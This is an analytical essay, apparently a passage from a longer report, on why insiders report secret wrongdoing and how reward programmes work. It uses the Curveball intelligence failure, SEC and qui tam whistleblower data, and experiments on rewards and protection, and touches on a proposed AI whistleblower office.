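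Nobody put this information together, partly because everyone assumed that checking the source was someone else's job. The DIA believed analysts should judge a source by whether his information fitted with other material, while the analysts assumed the people collecting the information had checked him. When the BND allowed the United States to use the story in public, CIA leaders took this as a sign that the Germans trusted it. But the BND had agreed only to the story's use, and its president had written in December 2002 that Curveball would not appear publicly and that American officers still could not see him. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, says he never saw this letter.

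By late 2002 two parts of the CIA were arguing over Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations, says a German official had privately warned him about Curveball that autumn. The official later told Tenet that he had not called Curveball a fabricator, only a single source whose information nobody could verify. Drumheller's colleague Margaret Henoch raised her doubts in an email, and the two sides met just before Christmas but could not agree. The agency's weapons analysts had already used Curveball's reports for the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the official joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. Prados thinks this gave them a stake in Curveball being right.

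Accounts of the last few days conflict. Drumheller says he told the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in late January that Curveball was probably a fabricator. McLaughlin says he remembers no such conversation and would have kept the material out of the speech if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet not to use the story when they spoke by telephone on the night of 4 February. Tenet remembers only asking for a phone number. Prados finds the denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence, including emails and several colleagues' recollections. Even if the denials are true, the doubts had circulated widely inside the agency for weeks, and no one with authority had acted on them.

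The next morning Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about an "eye-witness account" of the mobile plants and said other sources had corroborated it. In May, after the invasion, the CIA and the DIA published a paper claiming troops had found such plants. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days, and later investigators agreed with the bureau.

CIA officers questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the contradictions in his story. They had also learned that he lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the mobile plants, and that travel records showed he was outside Iraq when the fatal accident supposedly happened. These checks relied partly on interviews with his relatives and former colleagues in Baghdad, which Americans could not have conducted before the war. The CIA withdrew his reports that spring,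 more than a year after the speech.

### Asylum or revenge

Curveball may have lied to get a residence permit. He was an asylum seeker, and Prados writes that his application automatically led to interviews with the authorities. A story about secret weapons would have made him more interesting to them than other Iraqis in the refugee centre.

Curveball has given a different explanation. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up the trucks, and said, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime." According to him, the BND approached him only after Germany had settled his asylum case in March 2000, so he had no need to lie for asylum. He also said that later that year BND officers met his former boss, who told them there were no trucks. He said he backed down when they confronted him, and they left him alone until 2002. He claimed they then threatened to keep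 his pregnant wife out of Germany unless he cooperated.

His timetable conflicts with the WMD Commission's, in which the DIA began sending out his reports in January 2000, two months before the date he gives. He has also admitted lying, and the motive he claims, overthrowing a dictator, is more flattering than wanting a German residence permit. But asylum alone cannot easily explain why he kept adding to the story for so long, and he could have had both motives.

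Whether he received asylum before or after the detailed questioning matters for anyone designing an offer to insiders. If he lied to get asylum, deciding his case before the questioning would have removed that motive. If he already had asylum, early protection would not have stopped him, because someone who hates the government he is informing on still has a reason to lie. His claim about his wife, if true, also shows that officials can misuse a family safeguard by threatening to withhold it, which gives an informant a reason to keep talking even if he has nothing true to say.

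### How many who pass are genuine

If genuine insiders are rare, most of the stories that pass even a good screening process will be false. Suppose that 1,000 people claim to know about a secret weapons programme and 20 of them (2%) really do. If screening passes 90% of the genuine insiders and 10% of the others, 18 genuine insiders and 98 others will get through. These figures are invented, but most interviewers probably could not screen this accurately.

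It passes 18 of the 20 genuine insiders (90%) and 98 of the 980 others (10%). Of the 116 people who pass, only 18 are genuine:

18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

Even when screening rejects 90% of false claims, a claim that passes has only a 16% chance of being true, because there were so many more false claims than true ones to begin with. An official who knows only the rejection rate might put that chance at 90%.

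Corroboration changes this quickly, provided that each new check is independent of the last. Suppose officials apply further checks that are as accurate as the first:

| Checks passed | Genuine people left | False claimants left | Share who are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two | about 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| Three | about 15 | about 1 | 94% |

Applicants who pass the third check are very credible, but by then officials have turned away about a quarter of the genuine insiders. Rejection could be disastrous for someone who has already broken with their government, so it is better to keep rejected applicants safe while the checks continue than to send them home.

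The shares in the table are much too high if the checks overlap. Agencies that read the same transcripts add no further check, so the share stays at 16% however many of them agree. If half of the liars who fooled the first check also fool the second, perhaps because both compare the story with the same published reports, the share rises only to about 25%.

Much of the support for Curveball showed only that the trucks he described could exist. McLaughlin recalled hearing that an independent laboratory had judged Curveball's processes to be workable, but a liar with some technical training could pass that test as easily as an honest witness. Curveball later said that any engineer in his field could have answered the BND's questions. Another source behind Powell's claim of corroboration was an Iraqi defector whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002. According to the WMD Commission,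 analysts kept using his report because the DIA had failed to withdraw it.

Evidence against a story should also lower confidence in it. Suppose that, among the 116 people who passed the first check, satellite images would contradict one in ten genuine insiders, because of bad luck or deception, and half of the liars. If the images contradict a story, the chance that it comes from a genuine insider falls from 16% to under 4%. Analysts who saw the wall decided that Iraq must have built it to fool them, and their confidence stayed roughly where it was.

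Kamel was a much easier case. Everyone knew what job he had held, so the inspectors did not need to establish his access, only whether he was telling the truth. They could compare his answers with the documents from the farm and the findings of four years of inspections. For an unknown claimant, the easiest useful check is often a routine one, such as whether he worked where he says he did and was in the country at the time.

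Rewards and asylum can also change who comes forward. Suppose an offer doubled the number of genuine insiders to 40 but drew five times as many false claimants as before. Screening would then pass 36 genuine people and 490 false ones. The genuine share would fall from 16% to 7%, although officials would have twice as many real insiders to find. The offer could still be worthwhile if claims take few resources to check. Those who pay for tips about financial fraud have to make the same judgement.

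How much certainty officials need depends on what they mean to do. A 16% chance that a germ weapons plant exists justifies a search but falls far short of justifying a war. On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had already searched several sites for mobile germ plants. They had found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

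## Reward programmes in finance and public contracting

American agencies routinely pay insiders for information about fraud, so there is much better evidence on these rewards than on rewards for exposing weapons. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a large penalty. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that cheat the government and keep part of what they recover. Field studies mostly suggest that such rewards bring in useful information and deter some fraud. But the wrongdoer's payments fund these rewards, and a government hiding a weapons plant is unlikely to pay a fine.

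### How the SEC programme works

Congress created the SEC programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The SEC must pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1m. Unlike claimants under the 1955 weapons law, those the SEC turns down can appeal to a court.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials choose the percentage. They normally start from the full 30% if that is no more than $5m and nothing counts against the whistleblower. Otherwise they weigh how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped investigators. They pay less to people who took part in the fraud, waited too long to report it or interfered with the company's own compliance system.

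Whistleblowers file tips online or on paper and sign declarations under penalty of perjury, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them, but the SEC must learn who they are before it pays an award.

Foreigners can also claim rewards from the SEC, which in 2014 awarded more than $30m to someone living abroad. However, its rules exclude people who got their information as employees of a foreign government, which would rule out most weapons scientists. Foreign whistleblowers who qualify for a reward may still not be protected from retaliation. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), an American appeals court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover a Taiwanese employee who had reported suspected bribery in Asia.

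### Tips, awards and delays

By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2bn to 444 people (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). The recent tip counts below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The numbers of people come from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) and, for the latest year, from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

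| Year to 30 September | Tips | Total awarded | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | $600m | 68 | $8.8m |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255m | 47 | $5.4m |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60m | 48 | $1.3m |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158m | 65 | $2.4m |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. In April 2026 the SEC awarded one whistleblower more than $50m, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026). Wang found that by early August three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded that year, while 14 others had received less than $500,000 each.

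In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 claimants and granted them to 48, a refusal rate of about 85%. Former agency lawyers told Global Investigations Review that regulators had stopped making whistleblowers a priority (*“Disturbing” Drop in Whistleblower Payouts Alarms Lawyers*, 2026). Lawyers who represent whistleblowers usually take a share of awards, so they have an interest in larger ones, but payouts have in fact fallen since 2023.

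Claimants also wait a long time. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reports on an audit that found whistleblowers waited more than a year on average for a final decision on their award, down from nearly four years before late 2019. This excludes the investigation, which can take several years. The U.S. Senate bill *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would generally give the SEC a year to make its first decision on a claim. Outten & Golden calculate that $110m of the $171m the SEC paid out in fiscal 2025 was for awards it had made in earlier years.

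### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act dates from the American Civil War, when contractors were charging the Union Army for shoddy or missing supplies. It allows *qui tam* suits, named after a Latin phrase for a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. According to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*, the person suing originally got half of the money recovered. In 1943 Congress responded to abuses by cutting whistleblowers' powers and ending guaranteed payment, and the suits nearly disappeared. They returned after 1986, when Congress set the whistleblower's share at 15% to 30% and let the government recover three times its losses. This history fits the idea that few people come forward when officials can refuse to pay them, although Congress changed several things at once.

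A whistleblower files a *qui tam* suit in secret, giving a copy only to the government, which has 60 days, or longer if the court agrees, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If the government declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. From 2009 to mid-2020 the government joined about a quarter of the suits. About 90% of those ended in a settlement, as did about 10% of the rest, so roughly 30% of all suits settled. In 2024 *qui tam* suits brought in about $2.4bn.

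The government can also end a suit it declined to join. Judge Don Willett explained this power in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett 2026), a November 2026 appeals court ruling against Brook Jackson, who had challenged the integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. These may have been good reasons in her case, but the same power would help a government stop a lawsuit about a programme it wanted to hide.

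*Qui tam* may not survive in its present form. The US Constitution gives executive power to the president, and critics argue that Congress cannot hand part of it to private citizens. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that a whistleblower who sues for the government is an officer who was not properly appointed. An appeals court overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the judges sent two other arguments back to the lower court, including the claim that *qui tam* interferes with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

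Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about *qui tam*, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) expects further challenges. The Third Circuit heard arguments in March 2026 over a $1.64bn award against the drug company Janssen, in a case the government had not joined. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that one judge's questions suggested she might object only to suits that whistleblowers pursue alone. That case and one in another appeals court were still pending in September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* (2026). The Justice Department is defending the law.

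A ruling against *qui tam* would not directly threaten the SEC programme, because SEC officials bring its cases. But it could remove an insider's main way of pursuing a case for a reward when officials are not interested.

### Whether the money works

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the cases exposed by someone outside management, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

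"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" tests whether money matters by comparing healthcare with other industries. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so their employees can seek rewards through *qui tam* suits. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the others. The gap is large, but employees exposed 17% of all the frauds, which implies that only about one case in nine was in healthcare. Healthcare also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. For example, a nurse or billing clerk may recognise a false bill more easily than a bank employee recognises a false valuation.

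In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared False Claims Act suits across parts of the country where courts treated whistleblowers more or less generously, rather than across industries. Where the financial incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more suits and the government investigated for longer. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak cases, both shares should have fallen. Companies may settle more readily where courts favour whistleblowers, even if the cases are no better, but that would less easily explain why the government joined a larger share.

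Rewards may also deter fraud, because managers expect someone to report it. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies were already exposed to state whistleblower laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the new SEC programme should have changed less for them. Using these companies as a comparison group, Berger and Lee estimated that Dodd-Frank cut the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies by 12% to 22%. Researchers cannot count undetected frauds, so the estimate depends on how well their measures track them. It could also be biased if pension funds chose companies where fraud would have changed differently even without Dodd-Frank.

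The largest estimated benefit comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis used records of whistleblower suits and Medicare payment data to compare spending on the treatments involved in several large cases with an estimate of what it would have been without the suits. Settlements worth $1.9bn were followed by savings of nearly $19bn over about five years. These were successful cases about costly frauds, so the average suit probably saves much less. Medicare also tightened some of its payment rules during the same period, so it is debatable how much of the saving was due to the whistleblowers.

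A newer study, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), offers less support for money as a motive. It drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Money seemed to be a motive in 27% of the cases and a moral reason in at least 87%. But rewards were rarely available to these people, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how many would respond to one. The sample also excludes people who stayed silent, whom rewards are meant to persuade.

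The field studies are good evidence that money increases reporting of fraud, but weaker evidence about insiders who face prison. Reporting fraud also carries serious risks. Dyck and his colleagues found that 82% of the employee whistleblowers they could identify had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. A large award can make up for a lost career, but it is much harder to say what sum would make up for ten years in prison.

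### Worthless tips, waiting and internal reporting

Rewards attract many worthless tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Whistleblower lawyers interviewed for *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) said that artificial intelligence is now causing a surge of tips, though they expect some of these to produce good cases.

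The volume of tips matters because officials can miss the good ones. In February 2026 the SEC denied someone an award because its staff had not read their submission, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC’s Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* (2026). The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, but the incident shows why an insider might doubt that anyone will read a report.

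*Qui tam* suits have a better filter against weak claims because most whistleblowers need a lawyer, and a lawyer who is paid only for winning has good reason to turn weak cases away. This may be why Dey and her colleagues found that stronger incentives did not lower the quality of suits. Dyck and his colleagues also found no sign that healthcare had more frivolous cases than industries without *qui tam*. An inspectorate that offered money through a website would lack this filter and could expect more false stories like Curveball's. It could use independent lawyers to screen claims, but they would need permission to hear secrets.

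A percentage reward could also tempt insiders to let a fraud grow. Suppose the penalty rises by 30% for every year the fraud continues. Waiting a year then raises the award by 30%, but a colleague may report first. With a 25% chance of that, the expected award falls to 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 times its original value. If the SEC cuts the whistleblower's share from 30% to 20% for delay, waiting reduces the award even if nobody else knows about the fraud.

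The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025. In July 2026 it criticised a whistleblower who had waited at least 27 months, including about a year after learning of the programme and hiring a lawyer, though it still awarded about $3.5m. Some people clearly wait, but fear or uncertainty could also explain their delay. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, although few of them had a reward to wait for.

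Insiders in a covert programme could be more tempted to delay reporting, because fewer other people might report first. If nine colleagues each have a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that one of them reports first is under 9%. If a percentage-based reward grew by 30% a year and was not reduced for delay, waiting would then pay well. A fixed reward avoids this because it does not grow.

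Companies worry that rewards will lead staff to bypass internal compliance departments. US law gives staff some reason to do so, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. But SEC rules encourage internal reporting. If a whistleblower tells the company first and the SEC within 120 days, the SEC dates their claim from the internal report, and using internal channels can raise the award.

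In its earlier reports, the SEC said that about four in five insiders who won awards had first raised the problem internally. The law review article *Going Darker* criticises the SEC for dropping this figure from its 2022 report. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample also reported internally first. These figures suggest that many people still go to their employer first, but they do not show what would have happened without rewards. The award figures also omit problems that companies fixed after an internal report, which would be the best evidence that internal reporting works.

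The objection is weaker when the leadership itself ordered the covert programme, because leaders would then mainly learn from an internal report which insiders to watch.

### Paying when there is no fine

A share of penalties can be worthless even in finance. The whistleblowers McPherson and Barr helped expose a fraud at a company that then went bankrupt. A bankruptcy court eventually returned about $1bn to investors, but the SEC said the men were not entitled to any of it, according to Financial Advisor's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Despite Record Surge in Tips*. In June 2026 the SEC awarded a company's chief compliance officer the maximum 30%, but could pay nothing at the time because it had collected no money.

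The SEC already pays whistleblowers from a fund that held about $319m at the end of September 2025. The money comes from penalties in earlier cases, so the SEC does not have to wait for Congress to provide more. But the fund does not help someone like McPherson or Barr, because the size of each award still depends on what the SEC collects in the whistleblower's own case. A reward for exposing a secret weapons plant would need a different formula as well as a different source of money.

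Rewards based on penalties also depend on how actively officials enforce the law. The SEC imposed about $1.1bn in penalties and other financial remedies in fiscal 2026, the lowest total since 2008, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). If all of that money had come from whistleblowers' cases and the SEC had collected it, awards would have totalled at most about $330m. Insiders deciding whether to report cannot know how strict the regulator will be when their case ends several years later.

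The problem is worse when the wrongdoer is a state. No court can easily make a government pay a penalty for breaking an arms treaty, and a government's own courts may not treat the programme as illegal. *Qui tam* suits do not help either, because a contractor that builds a secret weapon the government ordered has not defrauded the government. A suit might be possible if the contractor had falsely certified that its work complied with a treaty, but the government could ask the court to dismiss it.

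A secret AI project at a private company is closer to ordinary fraud. The company has assets and courts can fine it, so paying the whistleblower a percentage of the fine could work if the law sets a large enough penalty. Beri and Baker recommend a 10% to 30% share for an AI whistleblower office, in line with the SEC's. But a share gives nothing to a researcher who reveals a danger that no law forbids. It also would not work well if the AI project belonged to a government.

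A fixed public fund would pay a set amount for confirmed information, whether or not anyone paid a fine.

| | Share of penalties | Fixed public fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The wrongdoer | Taxpayers or treaty members |
| If nobody collects a fine | No reward | Full reward |
| Size of reward | Grows with the penalty | Known in advance |
| Reason to delay reporting | Can be strong | Weak |
| Likely failure | Enforcement slows or the wrongdoer cannot pay | The sum is too small or officials refuse to pay |

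Such a fund need not cost much. If treaty members offered $10m for each confirmed report of a covert programme and expected to pay one award every four years, the average cost would be $2.5m a year. A reserve of $30m would cover three awards in quick succession, and is half of what the SEC awarded in 2025, its lowest total in recent years. A fixed sum also protects the fund from a single very large claim. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar programme for derivatives markets, awarded nearly $200m to one whistleblower in 2021 and has at times had trouble funding its programme.

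A fixed reward may be too low for the people who know most. A reward of $10m would be much less than an executive with $50m of shares in an AI company would give up by exposing it. For disclosures about companies, it would therefore make sense to guarantee a fixed minimum and add a percentage of any fine a regulator later collects. Insiders who expose a state's weapons programme would probably receive only the fixed sum.

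A fund also needs a clear test for payment, because it cannot wait for a successful prosecution. It could pay once inspectors confirm the central claim, or once a panel independent of the member governments finds it more likely true than not. The 1955 Atomic Weapons Rewards Act offers a fixed maximum from public money, and no one is known to have collected it. Whether an insider can rely on being paid therefore matters more than where the money comes from.

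In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the decision rule, an insider facing prison had an expected loss of $1.5m. Based on the SEC's 2025 record, a claimant would have had about a 15% chance of an award averaging $1.3m, so the expected award was roughly $0.2m, far less than that loss. An insider with excellent evidence could expect better odds, but most people who send tips never make a claim. A guaranteed $10m would far exceed the expected loss, though some insiders would still refuse to risk prison.

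An award that arrives years later also cannot help an insider pay for a lawyer or get their family out of the country before an arrest. A public fund could cover these costs as soon as officials found a report credible, and pay the main reward once inspectors had confirmed the report.

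## Experiments and case studies on why people report

Field data on fraud cover only the reports that people made, so they reveal little about insiders who saw the same thing and kept quiet. Laboratory researchers can create the wrongdoing, observe everyone who had a chance to report it, and change one incentive at a time. But most of their participants are students who risk only a few dollars.

### A firm with a dishonest manager

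Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They grouped participants into "firms" of a manager and two employees, while six other people in each session acted as members of the public. The members of each firm first did puzzles for shared pay, to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double the firm's fund, which also benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1.

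In the experiment, employees had to decide in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, whistleblowers received a $5 reward, so reporting earned them $2.50 overall. In some sessions, members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money.

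| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden, no public judgement | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden, public judgement | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible, no public judgement | 23% | 21% |
| Harm visible, public judgement | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised willingness to report by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings. Butler and his colleagues found no sign that payment weakened the effect of public approval by making whistleblowers look greedy, as they had expected it might. When the public knew about the harm, the prospect of judgement increased reporting only if there was also a reward.

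The exception is the third row, where the reward had no effect. The researchers suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each group contained only 20 to 34 employees, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

The rows on hidden harm are closest to a covert programme, which the public does not know about and which may not have hurt anyone yet. When the harm was hidden, public judgement tended to reduce reporting, presumably because employees expected people to see them as disloyal. This modestly supports letting insiders report anonymously.

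### When payment weakens the motive

Underhill's *Money That Costs Too Much* reports that legal scholars in a range of fields share Rotblat's concern about crowding out. In the decision rule, crowding out would mean that offering a reward R lowers the moral motive M. The $1m reward in the earlier example has an expected value of $0.2m, so it would backfire if the offer reduced M by more than $0.2m. Rewards that insiders do not expect to receive are therefore the most likely to do harm.

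Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, looked for the effect in survey experiments with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. They compared rewards, protection, a legal duty to report and penalties for staying silent, and found that offering money would sometimes reduce reporting. They also observed a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think themselves more ethical than others. This is a reason to distrust how willing people say they are to report in any survey, including the 1958 poll. Comparisons between incentives should be more reliable, since people probably overstate their willingness by a similar amount under each one.

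According to ASIS's *Whistleblowing* (2018), Berger, Perreault and Wainberg gave 166 graduate accounting students descriptions of a fraud and asked how likely it was that someone would report it. The students thought a report more likely when a reward was available. But if the programme had a minimum threshold and the fraud fell below it, they thought a prompt report less likely. Berger and colleagues concluded that in such cases a reward programme may discourage reporting more than having no programme at all. This finding applies to frauds too small to qualify for any reward, so it does not show that small rewards discourage reporting.

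In an interview with Hellegaard (2017), in *Financial Awards Can Actually Discourage Whistleblowers*, Wainberg says the reason is that mentioning money turns a question of right and wrong into a calculation of costs and benefits. The thresholds also made participants more likely to expect that a whistleblower would wait for the fraud to grow. Such predictions about someone else's behaviour are weaker evidence than choices participants make with their own money at stake. Still, a fund that pays only for a fully confirmed weapons programme would create a similar threshold. A technician with one suspicious purchase order might decide that it was not worth reporting. Small payments for useful pieces of evidence would reduce that risk.

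The most worrying result is that payment can reduce reporting when colleagues may be punished. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) cites a field experiment in which Stefano Fiorin asked staff of Afghanistan's education ministry to report colleagues' absences. When they expected penalties to follow, 15% reported an absence without payment and 10% did so for money. When Fiorin guaranteed that the reports would not reach the government, payment raised reporting from 6% to 12%. People seem to have disliked taking money to get a colleague punished. The first result is more relevant to weapons laboratories, where an insider's report could send colleagues to prison.

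Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash did. A reward programme could let insiders direct some or all of their award to a charity, which may encourage reporting at no extra cost to the fund.

### Protection and false reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied what happens when reporting protects an employee from dismissal. Their 648 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer could misbehave at a bystander's expense, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor then decided whether to investigate. Some employees were less productive than a replacement, which gave their employers a financial reason to dismiss them.

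In the main comparison, any report, true or false, protected the employee who made it.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% |
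| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection produced more true reports, but prosecutors did not catch more offenders, because they ignored about a third of the reports. Employers did not misbehave less either. When the researchers removed employers' productivity reason for dismissing weaker employees, the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell by nearly the same amount, from 94% to 65%.

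False reports explain only part of this. In another version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour. False reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among the others. Some 76% of reports were true, compared with 71% without protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of them. Prosecutors may have distrusted whistleblowers simply for having something to gain.

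Asylum could also encourage false reports, since applicants benefit from telling officials a story. Protecting people only after their claims are confirmed would deter some liars but leave honest insiders exposed while they wait. In the laboratory, an investigation settled the facts at once, whereas checking a claim about a secret factory can take years. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the stricter rule as policy, partly because of such delays.

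Wallmeier's own experiment was more encouraging. A manager could embezzle money, an employee could report it, and the two then played a game in which they earned more by trusting each other. He tested two forms of protection, anonymity and "immunity", by which he meant a guaranteed income, not freedom from prosecution. Protection increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, but it also increased false reports. Wallmeier and Promann (2025) published a revised version under the same title.

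The two experiments probably produced different results on deterrence because every report in Wallmeier's automatically triggered an investigation, while prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment could ignore reports. This suggests that protecting insiders will not deter a violator who expects the inspectorate to do nothing.

Wallmeier also found that managers cooperated less with employees who had both kinds of protection. The protections deterred most embezzlement, so managers had fewer chances to see who would stay loyal. He treats this as a hidden drawback, which it is for an ordinary company. It would help against a covert programme, because the leaders need to trust the people who know about it.

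In most of the experiments, people report more when they have less to lose by reporting or are paid more for it. Wallmeier cites work by Klaus Ulrich Schmolke and Verena Utikal in which rewards, fines for silence and simple commands all increased reporting. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, reviewed the economic literature and concluded that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects. Findings on crowding out are much less consistent, since it appears in some settings and not in others.

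### How large a reward should be

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) models the optimal reward for reporting. According to Beri and Baker's summary, this reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower personally stands to lose by reporting. False reports limit how well rewards work.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let g be the gain from breaking the law and F the fine. Let t be the chance that a guilty company has to pay the fine, and f the chance that an innocent one has to pay because of a false report. Breaking the law then pays if:

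g > (t − f)F

Suppose a company would gain $20m by breaking the law and the fine is $40m. Its chance of being fined is 70% if it breaks the law (t) and 10% if it obeys (f). Breaking the law adds 0.6 × $40m = $24m to its expected fines, so a company that cares only about money obeys. If larger rewards attract enough convincing lies to raise f to 30%, the added cost falls to $16m and the company breaks the law, because obeying now gives it less protection from a fine. False reports weaken this deterrent only when they succeed, so an office that rejects nearly all of them can receive many without weakening it much.

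Now let c be the insider's expected personal loss from reporting, which is pL in the decision rule. An insider who cares only about money will report if the expected reward exceeds c. If c is $1.5m and the chance of payment is 20%, the reward has to exceed $7.5m. If c is ten times as large because the insider could face decades in prison, the reward has to exceed $75m.

Beri and Baker point out that the reward should stay below the fine, because otherwise the whistleblower and the wrongdoer could plan the offence together, pay the fine and split what was left of the reward. With a $40m fine, the $75m reward is too large. But if moving the family to safety reduced the expected loss by the same proportion as in the earlier example, from $15m to $3m, a reward just above $15m would be enough. Reducing a very large personal loss is therefore more practical than trying to compensate the whistleblower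 for it.

In a 2009 paper, Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur found that how readily an authority should act on reports depends on why people make them. According to Mechtenberg and her colleagues, the motives in their model include a wish to clear one's conscience, concern for society and disgruntlement. The conditions below simplify the model, with v as the chance that the authority acts and c again as the insider's expected loss.

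| Motive | The insider reports when | If the personal loss is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing one's conscience | Relief from having told someone > c | Only the most troubled insiders report, however active the authority is |
| Concern for society | v × value of the harm prevented > c | Insiders may still report a grave danger if they expect action |
| Disgruntlement | v × satisfaction from the punishment > c | Few grudges are worth prison |

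Suppose an insider values preventing a germ weapon at $30m and has an expected loss of $15m from reporting it. If concern for society is the only motive, the insider reports only if the chance that the report leads to action is above 50%. A more effective inspectorate would persuade this person, but it would make little difference to someone who mainly wants to stop keeping the secret. Reducing the personal loss makes reporting more likely under all three motives. An inspectorate rarely knows its informants' motives in advance, so reducing their losses is the safer policy.

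### Thirty famous cases and 26 interviews

Case studies cover people who took much bigger risks than students do. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases, which began between 1978 and 2020, from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews with the whistleblower where they could. They left an entry blank if the evidence was poor, so some of their figures are ranges.

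At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, 27% had a financial one, and at least 33% had a grudge. Many had more than one motive. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

The sample is biased towards successful reports, leaving out people whose reports went nowhere and those who stayed silent. If 87% of the silent colleagues also had moral misgivings, conscience would not explain who reports. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by collecting information on colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too patchy to publish.

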